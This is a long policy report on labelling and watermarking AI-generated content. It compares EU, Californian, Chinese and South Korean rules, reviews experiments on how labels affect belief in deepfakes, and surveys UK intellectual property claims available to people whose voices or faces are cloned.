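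The EU divides the duty to mark and label content between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses one in a professional capacity. If a magazine's designer makes a realistic cover picture with Google's image generator, Google has to mark the file, and the magazine has to label the picture if it is a deepfake. The designer has no separate duty. A company that orders an advert from an agency and lets the agency decide whether to use AI has no duty either.

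Private individuals don't count as deployers. The European Commission's examples of exempt use include making deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreading them on social media. The parent who shares a faked clip of the head teacher would therefore have no duty to label it, although other laws might apply. The provider of the AI system would still have to mark the clip.

Platforms that only carry other people's content aren't deployers either. The European Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, but the AI Act doesn't oblige them to. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks such as disinformation. This duty is looser than having to label each AI-made post, though reading the marks can help platforms meet it.

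California will go further by requiring large platforms, from 1 January 2027, to check content for provenance data and show users what they find. The rule covers social networks, file-sharing sites, mass-messaging services and search engines that had more than two million unique monthly users in the previous year. It applies when platforms show content to users, the stage at which Indicator's audits found many labels missing.

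From that date, California will also prohibit websites from knowingly offering downloads of AI systems that don't add the required disclosures, according to Mayer Brown (2025), an international law firm. The rule is meant to deal with people who run models on their own computers. The EU applies its marking duty to free and open-source systems too, but puts it on whoever released the system, who may be a small group of volunteers and harder for an authority to find than a large hosting site.

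China places duties on AI providers, platforms and users, and prohibits tampering with labels. South Korea places duties on companies that provide AI services.

### What the label has to look like

The EU's marking duty requires companies to make their marks machine-readable and to give people a way to detect them. The marking technique must also be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as is technically feasible. Interoperable means that one company's marks and detectors should work with those of other companies.

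A voluntary code, finalised in June 2026, gives details on how to meet the Act's requirements. Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The law firm Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the drafters found no single technique that meets all the requirements. Companies that sign must therefore use at least two layers of marking where necessary, such as metadata and a watermark. They must also offer a detection tool.

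The European Commission reported that about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act, and can expect more questions from regulators.

For deepfakes, the EU requires a label that people can see or hear without any special tool, so the user can't rely on the provider's hidden mark. The code offers an optional EU icon and suggests a spoken notice for audio.

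California requires providers to include a hidden disclosure and to offer users the option of a visible one. The hidden disclosure must name the provider and the system and give the date of creation. It must also be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as that is technically feasible. Ordinary metadata alone would hardly meet that standard, because a screenshot removes it. China requires both a label that people can perceive and information in the file's metadata, and it encourages watermarks and digital signatures. South Korea accepts notices or technical measures, but users must be able to recognise clearly that realistic content is AI-made.

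In both the EU and South Korea, an artist or film-maker has to disclose a deepfake but can do it in a way that doesn't spoil the work. In the EU, this lighter rule applies only if it is evident to the audience that the work is artistic, satirical or fictional. It doesn't cover a spoof news bulletin that many viewers would take for a real one.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

Both the EU and California changed their timetables, so older summaries of these rules can mislead. The EU's labelling and marking duties began on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU amended the AI Act to give systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output, as the law firm Cooley explains. That extension has ended, as Jarovsky (2026) noted on the day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, so all the EU duties described here now apply, though nobody has to label deepfakes made before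 August.

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but an amendment signed in October 2025 delayed it to 2 August, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). The Act applies to providers whose systems are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly visitors or users. These providers must also offer a free tool that detects content from their own systems.

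| Place | Who has a duty | Media | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers mark content | Text, images, audio, video | 2 August 2026 (2 December for older systems) |
| EU | Professional users label deepfakes and some public-interest text | Text, images, audio, video | 2 August 2026 |
| California | Large AI providers | Images, audio, video | 2 August 2026 |
| California | Large platforms and sites that host AI systems | Images, audio, video | 1 January 2027 |
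| China | Providers, platforms and users | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | January 2023, with further labelling measures from September 2025 |
| South Korea | AI service providers | Generated content, with a stricter rule for realistic images, audio and video | January 2026 |
| UK | Nobody | None | No duty |

The maximum EU fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore have to pay up to €30 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000. California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

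In the EU, the Commission's AI Office supervises providers that built both the AI system and the general-purpose model behind it, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. National authorities handle most other cases. Poland's authority opened on 28 October and was the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). The Polish authority can inspect companies, order them to correct breaches or stop using a system, and impose fines.

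### How foreign rules reach people in the UK

The UK government expects some benefit from other countries' rules. If a foreign AI company marks its content to comply with them, people in the UK may get the marks too. This is most likely when a company runs one product worldwide, because marking every image is often simpler than working out where each one will end up. Google signed the EU code in July, and its watermark has spread well beyond its own products. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Nvidia and OpenAI among the companies Google has worked with on such tools.

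EU law can also apply directly to British companies. A UK firm that sells an image generator in the EU has to mark its output like any other provider. A UK advertising agency may have to label a deepfake even if it has no office or client in the EU. The European Commission considers that the law covers a professional user outside the EU who foresees that people in the EU will see the content, and that posting a deepfake on the open internet is enough to be covered.

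But companies can confine a feature to the places that require it, as OpenAI does by default with its text watermark. If students in the UK and France give ChatGPT the same essay question, only the French student's answer may carry a watermark. Similarly, under the Californian rule on platforms, Instagram might show provenance data from January to all its users or only to those in California.

Some British content also falls outside the foreign rules. A UK company that offers an AI tool only to British customers doesn't come under EU law just because one of them sends a picture to a cousin in Spain. A deepfake advert shown only on screens in British bus shelters needs no EU label. The UK has no labelling duty of its own, so no British regulator can act when a company fails to label something that only people in the UK see.

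### Best practice or a legal duty

Most UK respondents, particularly those from the creative industries, wanted some form of regulation. They argued that without it, companies had developed a patchwork of voluntary approaches. Some suggested minimum standards that don't prescribe a technology. Several preferred to start with voluntary practice designed with industry, and to regulate only if that failed.

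Ministers have leaned towards the voluntary route. In early March 2026 an MP asked about legislation to require watermarks on AI images. Narayan replied on 12 March that the government believes "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" and would legislate where needed, based on evidence of "any serious gaps". A week later Narayan used the same words when asked about labelling requirements for social media.

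Regulating at the point of use doesn't suit labels very well. The users here are newspapers, advertisers and people who post videos. They can add a visible label, but someone who wants to deceive people won't. Only the company that runs the generator can mark the content before the user receives it, and a policy that regulated only users would leave the company free not to.

Whether there is a serious gap depends partly on whether the respondents were right about the patchwork. That was their opinion, but Indicator's audits give it some support. Platforms missed much of the AI content they had promised to label, partly because companies put their marks in different places. Both audits came before the EU and Californian duties began, so they are a reasonable guide to what voluntary labelling achieves. Most platforms improved between the two audits, though some of that improvement may have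 been preparation for the new laws.

It is too early to know whether a legal duty works better, because the last of the EU's marking duties took effect only days ago, but the lack of common standards gives some reason for doubt. Tech Policy Press noted that the EU code came out before there were common standards for testing marks, so companies will at first rely on their own tests. 凤凰网 reported that common technical standards for marks and detectors were still unfinished on 2 December. Until they exist, the EU allows each company to use its own watermark detector if it works with the others, so a journalist checking a suspicious clip may still have to try several tools even if every company obeys the law.

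Separate laws can also create a patchwork. California will require large platforms to show provenance data, which the EU's AI Act doesn't, but unlike the EU it doesn't require marks on text. When Meta signed the EU code, it warned that a growing number of different labels could end up "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land. Meta would benefit from lighter rules, but its concern is fair for the UK. A British duty with its own definitions would give companies another set of rules to follow and might give users another kind of label to learn. That is a reason to stay close to the EU's rules, in a voluntary code as much as in a law.

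The case for a UK duty is therefore stronger for platforms than for the large AI companies. Those companies already have to mark their content in the EU, and a similar UK rule would mainly affect features they now restrict to EU users, such as OpenAI's text watermark. No UK rule requires platforms to read the marks and show them to people, and the EU mostly just encourages it. California will require it from January 2027. If platforms label much more AI content there than in the UK that year, ministers will have the kind of evidence they have asked for.

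### A film and a fake news clip

A British studio making a period drama might use AI to remove television aerials from the rooftops and extend a row of Victorian shops. A video posted online might show a realistic AI-made newsreader announcing that a bank has frozen its customers' accounts.

If the studio releases the film in the EU, it doesn't have to label the backgrounds. The European Commission lists a film with real actors in front of an AI-generated background as an example of content that is not a deepfake. Cinema audiences don't expect the scenery to be authentic. The editing software's maker may have to put a hidden mark in the finished shots if the edits affect their meaning, but removing an aerial probably doesn't. Versions that never leave the studio's production process don't need a mark.

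If the studio also uses AI to make its lead actor look thirty years younger, the EU treats this as a deepfake and the studio must disclose it. Because the film is obviously fictional, the disclosure doesn't have to interrupt it, and a line in the opening titles would probably do. Pact would get its exemption for backgrounds but not for changes to actors. If the studio used the AI-extended street in a documentary about Victorian shops, the street would probably need an ordinary label, because viewers would think it was real.

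If a UK code followed the majority of respondents, the retouched street and the younger-looking actor would probably both count as AI-assisted content. The software might offer to attach a label, as Adobe suggested, but the studio could decline. A studio that also sold the film in the EU would need the disclosure there, and might keep it in the British version.

Under EU rules, whether the news clip needs a label depends on who made it. A company that made it for a video channel that earns advertising money has to label it clearly from the moment viewers first see it. The provider of the generator has to add a hidden mark. The company couldn't call the clip satire unless that was evident to viewers, and the ordinary labelling rule applies to a deepfake that is both creative and informative. A teenager who made the clip as a joke and posted it on a personal account would have no duty to label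 it. Viewers would then depend on the hidden mark and on a platform that chose to look for it.

Someone who wants to start a run on the bank won't label the clip in either case. The EU rule gives an authority grounds to fine that person if they acted professionally and the authority can find them. The hidden mark doesn't depend on the maker's honesty, but it helps only if the maker used a system that adds one and didn't remove the mark.

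Under UK best practice, a generator from a large company would probably still add the hidden mark, because the EU requires it. Nobody would have to add a visible label or face a fine under a labelling rule for leaving it off. But a voluntary code could cover people and companies that the EU's labelling duty leaves out. It could recommend that platforms read the marks and ask everyone who uploads a video whether AI made it. The teenager would then at least see the question before posting the clip.

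## What labels do to the people who see them

In the March statement, Kendall (2026) gave two reasons for labels: to inform consumers and to help protect them against disinformation and harmful deepfakes. Experiments support the first reason fairly well, as long as people notice and remember the label. The second has much less support. Labels make people slightly less likely to believe a false claim illustrated with an AI image, but they can also make people doubt true claims. In one set of experiments, about half of viewers still relied on a deepfake after being warned that it was fake.

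Nearly all the evidence on how labels affect people comes from survey experiments. Researchers randomly divide people into groups, show them the same post, article or video, add a label for only some groups, and compare their survey answers. Because the groups are random, a clear difference in their answers is probably due to the label.

### Whether people notice and understand a label

People can miss a label even in a survey that shows them a single post. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on 7,579 Americans in late 2023, using a small banner below each image. Some participants said they hadn't noticed the banner at first, and the researchers thought this might happen more often in a busy feed. The Dais' *human or ai* describes a Canadian experiment with a mock version of Facebook, in which small labels had no meaningful effect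 on trust or sharing and labels that filled the screen worked best.

People may also forget what they read on a label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 UK adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a similar AI-generated picture. Some of the photographs had a credit, and some of the AI pictures had a label. Participants remembered poorly where the picture had come from, and many thought that even the real photograph was AI-generated. The labels did little to correct these mistakes, which is discouraging if the aim is to inform consumers. Believing that the picture was AI-generated lowered demand for the news outlet's newsletter by about 10 percentage points, even when the photograph was real.

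People who take in a label mostly believe it. *It Works When It Works* reports that AI labels on political images made people think humans had been less involved in creating the images, whether or not AI had really generated them. A wrong label can therefore mislead people, who may believe it as readily as a correct one.

Readers can also take a label to mean more than it does. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that American and British participants assumed AI had written the whole article without human supervision. This supports the Association of Photographers' concern about labels on edited pictures.

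### Labels about process and labels about harm

A process label, such as "AI-generated", describes how content was made. A harm label warns people that the content may mislead them. An AI-generated video of a dancing teapot could carry a process label but would hardly need a harm label. A genuine photograph of an old flood, posted as if the flood happened this morning, could carry only a harm label.

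The foreign labelling laws mostly require process labels. Even the EU's deepfake label discloses only that the content is artificial. Process labels are easier to automate, because software can add one whenever it finds a watermark or a Content Credential. Neither shows whether a picture's caption is true, so a harm label usually needs a person to check the claim.

Wittenberg and colleagues compared the two kinds of label. In their first experiment, 3,223 people each saw one misleading AI image that had circulated online, either unlabelled or with one of four labels. The label "AI-Generated" reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers typically vary. If the answers followed a bell curve, a reduction of that size would move a typical person from the middle of the unlabelled group to about 44th out of 100, counting up from the person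 who believed the claim least. "Manipulated" reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations and "False" by 0.23, although the difference between "False" and "AI-Generated" could be due to chance.

The wording more clearly affected what people said they would do. "AI-Generated" had no measurable effect on their willingness to share or like the post, while the other three labels reduced both. In the second experiment, with 4,356 people, a label that mentioned both AI and the risk of being misled reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations, the largest effect of any label the team tested. Participants still rated "AI-Generated" well above "Misleading" for helping them understand how the image was made.

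Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, found no such difference between the two kinds of label. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts and asked whether the events in the pictures had happened. The "AI-generated" label lowered the perceived authenticity of AI images by 0.27 standard deviations, and the "Misleading" label lowered it by 0.28. But the small print under "Misleading" also mentioned AI, so the experiment compared a process label with a mixture of both kinds. The researchers suggest that people treat any label as a general signal to be careful.

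The reason an outlet gives for using AI can also change how people respond. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), Li and Lu found that people reacted better to an AI-generated news picture when the outlet said it was protecting someone's privacy than when it said it was saving money. Even so, they trusted the outlet less than if it had used a photograph.

These results mean that the taskforce should base a label's wording on its purpose. "AI-generated" is reasonable for informing people. A label meant to stop a deepfake from spreading probably needs to warn people that the content could mislead them, and somebody has to decide which posts deserve that warning.

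### Whether labels reduce belief in false claims

If an experiment contains only misleading AI images, a label that makes people doubt every AI image will look successful. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, avoided this problem by also including true claims and human-made pictures. The 1,354 participants, from the US and the EU, each saw 24 posts, six for each combination of true or false claim and human-made or AI-made picture. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw errors in one in three posts, either a label on a human-made picture or no label on an AI-made one.

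Labels did help slightly with false claims illustrated by AI pictures. Participants correctly judged these claims false 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% of the time when it didn't. They already rejected most of these claims without labels, which left little room for improvement.

Other experiments found that labels had no benefit or even backfired. In *It Works When It Works*, labels changed what people thought about the origin of political images but not whether they thought the content was true. The Debrief reported on an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label made false science posts seem more credible and accurate ones less so. This may be because some people associate AI with technical expertise. The evidence that labels slightly reduce belief is reasonably good for misleading images but mixed for other content.

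### Whether labels make messages less persuasive

A message can change someone's opinion without containing a false claim. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether labels make messages less persuasive, run with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read an argument written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

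The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points. Support rose by almost the same amount with the AI label as with no label, a difference of 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label could have removed some of the persuasive effect, but probably less than a fifth of it. Of the people who saw the label, 95% accepted that AI had written the message, so disbelief in the label can't explain the result. The label also had no measurable effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

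Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that few people have firm views about, and their label described the AI as an expert, which may have been more reassuring than a plain "AI-generated" label. They also point out that the messages relied on evidence and logic, which readers can assess without knowing the author. A label might matter more on a message that seemed to describe the writer's own experience, such as "I lost my job because of this policy", because readers would have a good reason to disregard it if they learned it came from a machine.

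*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) describes a British experiment with similar results. The experiment used a random sample of 3,861 adults, which represents the public better than the volunteer panels in most of these studies. In mid-2024, participants read an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an AI symbol and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy, but had no measurable effect on support for it.

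If a campaign used AI to flood social media with plausible arguments, labels would show readers that the arguments were AI-generated but would probably do little to make them less persuasive. This limits how well labels can protect against disinformation, even if every platform applies them correctly.

### Whether people rely on a deepfake after a warning

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested a much stronger warning than most platforms use. Before the video started, some participants read that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the first two experiments, with 175 and 275 Americans, the video seemed to show a local official admitting to taking a bribe. In the third, with 223 people in the UK, a vegan influencer seemed to confess to eating meat. Other participants saw a real video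 of an actor performing the same script.

The table shows the share of participants who thought the person was guilty and cited what they had seen in the video as a reason.

| Experiment and video | No warning | Warned that this video was a deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| 1: deepfake of the official | Not tested | 53% |
| 2: deepfake of the official | 86% | 47% |
| 2: real video of the official | 90% | 66% |
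| 3: deepfake of the influencer | 88% | 56% |
| 3: real video of the influencer | 83% | 79% |

The first two experiments also had a comparison group, which saw the video with the confession drowned out by slot machine noise. Only 12% and 10% of these participants judged the official guilty because of the video. The warning therefore reduced the deepfake's influence considerably but left much of it in place. The deepfake influenced even people who said they believed it was fake. In the UK experiment, half of them still relied on it to conclude that the influencer had eaten meat.

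Many participants also relied more on what they saw in the video than on the warning. Of the 30 people in the UK experiment who saw the warning and agreed that the video was a deepfake, only six mentioned the warning as a reason. Most pointed to something in the video, such as a visual defect. A warning might therefore convince fewer people as deepfakes improve and the defects disappear.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found the same partial effect in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. In the deepfake video, a fake witness accused a local politician of a hit-and-run. The warning made people less likely to believe the politician was guilty, but they still believed it much more than participants who never saw the video. In the second experiment, some participants also heard an introduction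 that described the witness as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and this introduction removed only about half of the deepfake's effect.

Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. People want a complete account of an event, and if a correction removes the only explanation without offering another, they may go on using the discredited one. The parents who saw the faked clip of the head teacher could accept that it was fake and still think a little worse of her. PsyPost's *deepfake videos degrade political reputations* similarly reports that fact-checks of deepfakes of politicians made people less likely to believe the videos but didn't repair the politicians' reputations. The bad feeling had largely faded by the end of the week, however.

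Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge an important weakness in these experiments, which is that the official and the influencer were fictional and participants knew little about them apart from the video. Some participants may have answered as they would about a character in a film, whose guilt doesn't depend on the film being real. They could have chosen "impossible to say", but the question may still have encouraged them to judge from what they had. The experiments also measured opinions rather than actions, such as voting, complaining to a school or moving money out of a bank. The question closest to a practical decision was whether the official was suitable for a public position, and people who had seen the deepfake with a warning answered more negatively than the comparison group.

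### Distrust of true content

An AI label doesn't show whether a claim is true, but people often use it as if it did. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, participants were less likely to believe true claims with AI-made pictures if they were in a group that saw labels. They were also more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures. To measure the overall effect, the researchers calculated how well participants could tell true claims from false ones:

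d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims a participant believes, and F is the share of false claims they believe. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who can't tell true claims from false ones believes both equally often and scores 0. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 in the two groups with labels, one of which saw some wrong labels. Those scores are roughly equivalent to believing 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and 40% and 25% with them. The drop is tiny and only just passed the usual test for statistical significance, but labels that helped people judge claims should have raised the score.

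*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports similar distrust in two much larger experiments, with 11,044 people in total. Labels on AI images in political news posts made people less willing to believe and share the posts, even when the claims were true. A charity that used an AI picture to protect a victim's identity could therefore lose some credibility by labelling it.

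This distrust may fade as people get used to AI. Before reading the article, half of the British participants in the experiment by Wang and colleagues saw a short explanation of generative AI and how news media use it. The label caused a drop in perceived accuracy that was 0.16 points smaller among them than among the others. The researchers suggest that part of the distrust came from unfamiliarity. In mid-2024, about half of the people they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure, so the effect could be smaller today.

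Warnings can also damage trust in authentic videos. When Clark and Lewandowsky told people that the real video of the official was a deepfake, the share who judged him guilty based on it fell from 90% to 66%. Someone caught on camera could benefit similarly by claiming that a real recording is fake. Even a general reminder that deepfakes exist made people less sure of the official's guilt after watching the real video, although it didn't make them more likely to call it fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings of this kind.

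### Extra trust in unlabelled content

If some AI images have labels, people may assume that unlabelled images are genuine. Researchers call this the implied-authenticity effect. It matters because platforms still miss much of the AI content they have promised to label.

Pawelczyk and colleagues designed their experiment to measure whether labelling some images makes people trust unlabelled ones more. In the groups that saw labels, only three of the six AI images had one. Participants in these groups rated unlabelled images as slightly more authentic than participants who saw no labels did. The increase was 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a fifth of the 0.09 reduction for labelled images. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also reports more trust in unlabelled content, but *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of the effect.

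Even a small effect can add up if most AI images have no label. Suppose a platform hosts 100 AI images and labels 14 of them, the rate Indicator found on Instagram in March 2026. The labels would reduce the perceived authenticity of those 14 by 0.091 each, or about 1.3 in total. The other 86 would gain 0.019 each, or about 1.6 in total, so people would trust the 100 images slightly more than if the platform had labelled none. At LinkedIn's rate of 67%, the reduction would be about 6.1 and the increase only 0.6. The labels would do more good than harm once the platform labelled more than about 17% of its AI images.

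This calculation is rough because it assumes that the effect stays the same however many labels people see, and it uses the average increase for all unlabelled images, including genuine photographs. For AI images alone, the measured increase was 0.011, which could be due to chance. With that figure, even Instagram's labels would do slightly more good than harm. But the calculation still shows why a code that asks platforms to add labels should also set a target for how many AI images they label.

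### Surveys and real feeds

All the experiments described so far took place in surveys or mock feeds. Participants had to look at each post and answer questions about it, often for payment. On a real platform, people scroll past most posts in a second or two, and few stop to consider whether a claim is true. Their results therefore probably overstate the effect of a typical label. Spearing and colleagues showed their warning on its own for at least five seconds, and note that real warnings are often subtle and may go unnoticed.

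Surveys also can't show what happens after months of seeing labels. People might learn to ignore them, as many do with cookie notices, or come to rely on them more. Wittenberg and colleagues say each further label might have less effect, but their participants saw only one post each.

Evidence from real feeds mostly concerns likes and comments. Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement* summarises research that combined eight experiments with an analysis of a million TikTok posts. Posts that people knew were made with AI received 7% to 8% fewer likes. Creators who disclose AI may also make different kinds of videos, so the label may not explain the whole difference on TikTok, but researchers could control for this in the experiments. Copenhagen Business School's *ai labels reduce social media engagement* describes a stronger effect on emotional posts than on informative ones. One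 of the researchers attributes this to people expecting a real person behind an emotional post.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) points out that this loss of engagement gives creators a reason not to disclose that they used AI. A shopkeeper who labels her AI-generated video of a seal may get fewer likes than a competitor who doesn't label a similar one. The problem is greatest where a platform relies on users to declare AI content, and smaller where it reads AI marks in the file.

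A randomised trial on a live platform would be the best way to learn what labels do in practice. *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* registers one such trial on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, with one control group and four groups that see different kinds of AI label. The taskforce could ask platforms to run a similar trial in the UK before it settles on a design.

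### What people say they want

Most of those who answered the UK consultation's questions on labels wanted them on wholly AI-generated content, but they don't represent the British public. Outside the UK, Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that most of their American and European participants also supported labels, according to CISPA, the German research centre where several of the researchers work. The same participants worried about missing and incorrect labels.

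People don't always prefer the labels that help them most. *Unspectacular Feed* cites an experiment in which readers preferred detailed notices about how a news outlet had used AI and who had checked the result. These notices led more people to check the sources, but also reduced trust in the outlet and subscriptions to it.

The popularity of labels is therefore weak evidence that they protect anyone from deception. It is better evidence for the first of Kendall's two purposes, because people can reasonably want to know whether a song or photograph is AI-made even if the answer doesn't change their opinions. A label can meet that wish if it is visible and correct.

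## What intellectual property law offers a person who has been replicated

A singer needs a legal claim to stop a song that uses an artificial copy of their voice, because a label only lets listeners know that the voice is artificial. Intellectual property law offers five claims that might help: copyright, performers' rights, moral rights, registered trade marks and passing off. All five are older than generative AI, and each protects something other than a person's voice or face, such as a recording or the reputation of a business.

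The song "Heart on My Sleeve" is a good test of all five. It appeared on streaming services in April 2023 with AI-generated vocals imitating the rapper Drake and the singer The Weeknd. It had more than nine million views and streams before it was taken down, according to the UK government. Suppose the tune and words were new, neither star had agreed to the song, and both wanted to sue in the UK.

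### Copyright

To win a copyright claim, a claimant has to own the copyright in a work and prove that someone copied all or a substantial part of it without permission. A pop record usually contains three works: the tune, the lyrics and the sound recording. The singer's voice isn't one of them, so a new recording of a cloned voice singing new words to a new tune copies none of the three, however closely it matches the original voice.

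On these facts, "Heart on My Sleeve" would probably not infringe copyright. If its maker had included a few seconds of a real Drake recording, the owner of the copyright in that recording might have a claim. A crude imitation that contains an unlicensed sample can therefore be easier to stop than a perfect imitation that contains none.

The person imitated often can't bring a copyright claim, because someone else owns the copyright. The first owner of copyright in a sound recording is its producer, and for a film it is the producer and principal director jointly. Someone who makes a voice clone may also infringe copyright by copying records to train the AI model, but that claim also belongs to the copyright owner. The singer may benefit if a record label sues, but usually can't start the case.

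### Performers' rights

Performers' rights, set out in Part 2 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, are closer to what a replicated singer needs because they belong first to the performer. Section 180 covers live performances of drama, dance, mime and music, readings of literary works, and variety acts. Sections 182 to 184 let performers decide whether someone may record a performance, copy the recording or distribute it. The rights last 50 years from the end of the year of the performance. If a recording comes out in that time, they last 50 years from the end of the year of release, or 70 for a sound recording.

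A singer who finds a bootleg of her concert on sale can easily show that someone used a recording without her consent. But the Act defines a recording as one made from the live performance, either directly or through a broadcast or another recording. A new performance generated by AI contains no recording of her, so the UK government thinks she is unlikely to be able to rely on these rights. Lord Justice Arnold, a senior judge who wrote the textbook *Performers' Rights*, notes that copying a performance, rather than a recording of it, doesn't infringe them. For the same reason, an impressionist can mimic a singer on stage without infringing her rights.

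Drake and The Weeknd would have the same difficulty. The song's maker may have copied their records to train a model, which could infringe their rights in those recordings, but the song itself isn't a copy of any of them. The two artists may also no longer hold those rights. The government has heard anecdotal evidence that performers often transfer them to the producer or director.

Most people have no performers' rights. The head teacher in the faked clip can't rely on them because speaking to parents isn't normally a kind of performance the Act covers.

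### The recreation of Peter Cushing

The nearest thing to a recent UK test concerned the actor Peter Cushing, who played Grand Moff Tarkin in the first *Star Wars* film (1977) and died in 1994. For *Rogue One* (2016), the film-makers used digital effects to recreate his face over the performance of another actor, Guy Henry. Cushing's estate had consented.

Their barrister later argued that they hadn't needed it, The Independent reported, because Cushing had authorised the original production company to record his performance, that company owned the rights in those copies, and the effects team had worked from them. No court has ruled on this. If the argument is right, an actor's old film contract could leave the estate with no say over a new performance, even while performers' rights in the old one still exist. For a film released in 1977, those rights would last until the end of 2027.

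The court case was instead based on an agreement Cushing made in 1993, when he was terminally ill. It allowed Tyburn, a film company, to use doubles and computer imagery to complete his part in a television film. Cushing also promised that if the film was never made, he wouldn't let anyone else recreate him without Tyburn's consent. Tyburn never made the film. It sued Lucasfilm and its production company, Lunak, for unjustly enriching themselves at its expense.

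The Court of Appeal struck out the claim in December 2025 in *Lunak Heavy Industries (UK) Limited & Anor v Tyburn Film Productions Limited* (2025), finding that nothing belonging to Tyburn had passed to the studio. Tyburn had only contractual rights, while the rights in Cushing's performances belonged to his estate. Tyburn had already settled its contract claims against the executors. On 6 May 2026 the UK Supreme Court refused permission to appeal in *Lunak Heavy Industries (UK) Ltd and another v Tyburn Film Productions Limited* (2026).

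The decision therefore leaves open whether a studio needs an actor's consent for a digital recreation. The judges mentioned "image rights" among the property of Cushing's estate, but they didn't have to decide whether such rights exist. The same court had said in 2015 that English law has none.

### Moral rights

Authors, film directors and performers have moral rights, which protect their connection to their work. They can waive these rights but can't transfer them. The attribution right lets them insist on a credit if they have asserted the right in writing. The integrity right lets them object if someone distorts or changes their work or performance in a way that harms their reputation.

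An actor could argue that a publisher had distorted her performance if it used AI to insert crude jokes into her recording of a novel. But if the publisher cloned her voice and generated the whole reading, there would be no performance of hers to distort. The attribution right wouldn't help her either, because she would want her name off the recording.

Authors and directors also have a right against false attribution, but the UK government lists no equivalent for performers. Drake might be able to use this right if the listing for "Heart on My Sleeve" named him as the songwriter, but not if it named him only as the singer.

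### Registered trade marks

A trade mark is a sign that shows which business a product or service comes from. Its owner can sue someone who uses the same sign, or a confusingly similar one, in the course of trade. Unlike copyright in a record, a trade mark can belong to the star. Many major musicians have registered their names, though not necessarily their voices, according to gunnercooke's *AI can clone your voice*. Harbottle & Lewis' *AI, deepfakes and the protection of personality rights* reports that the broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson has registered two photographs of his face.

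These registrations protect particular signs. Clarkson's might help against a replica that closely resembles one of the two photographs, but it doesn't give him control over every picture of his face. A voice itself can't be a trade mark, but a short clip can if people associate it exclusively with one business. The protection depends on the words in the clip. The law firm CMS notes that the singer Taylor Swift has applied to register the spoken phrases "Hey, it's Taylor" and "Hey, it's Taylor Swift". Even if she succeeds, the marks may do little against a clone of her voice that says something else.

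Fame can also make registration harder. In a case reported in 1999, the successor to Elvis Presley's merchandising business failed to register his name for toiletries. The judges concluded that people bought Elvis products because they carried his name, whoever had made them, so the name didn't identify which business the products came from.

If Drake had a UK trade mark for his name that covered music, he might have a claim against a commercial listing that named "Drake" as the artist. The uploader could then remove his name from the listing and leave the song unchanged. If a fan had posted the song for fun, the name might not have been used in the course of trade, which trade mark infringement requires.

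### Passing off and the doctored photograph

Passing off, which comes from court decisions, is the most promising of the five claims because it requires neither a copied recording nor a registration. A claimant has to prove three things. The first is goodwill, the reputation that attracts customers to the claimant's business. The second is a misrepresentation that leads people, or is likely to lead them, to think that the defendant's product comes from or is approved by the claimant. The third is resulting damage to the claimant's business.

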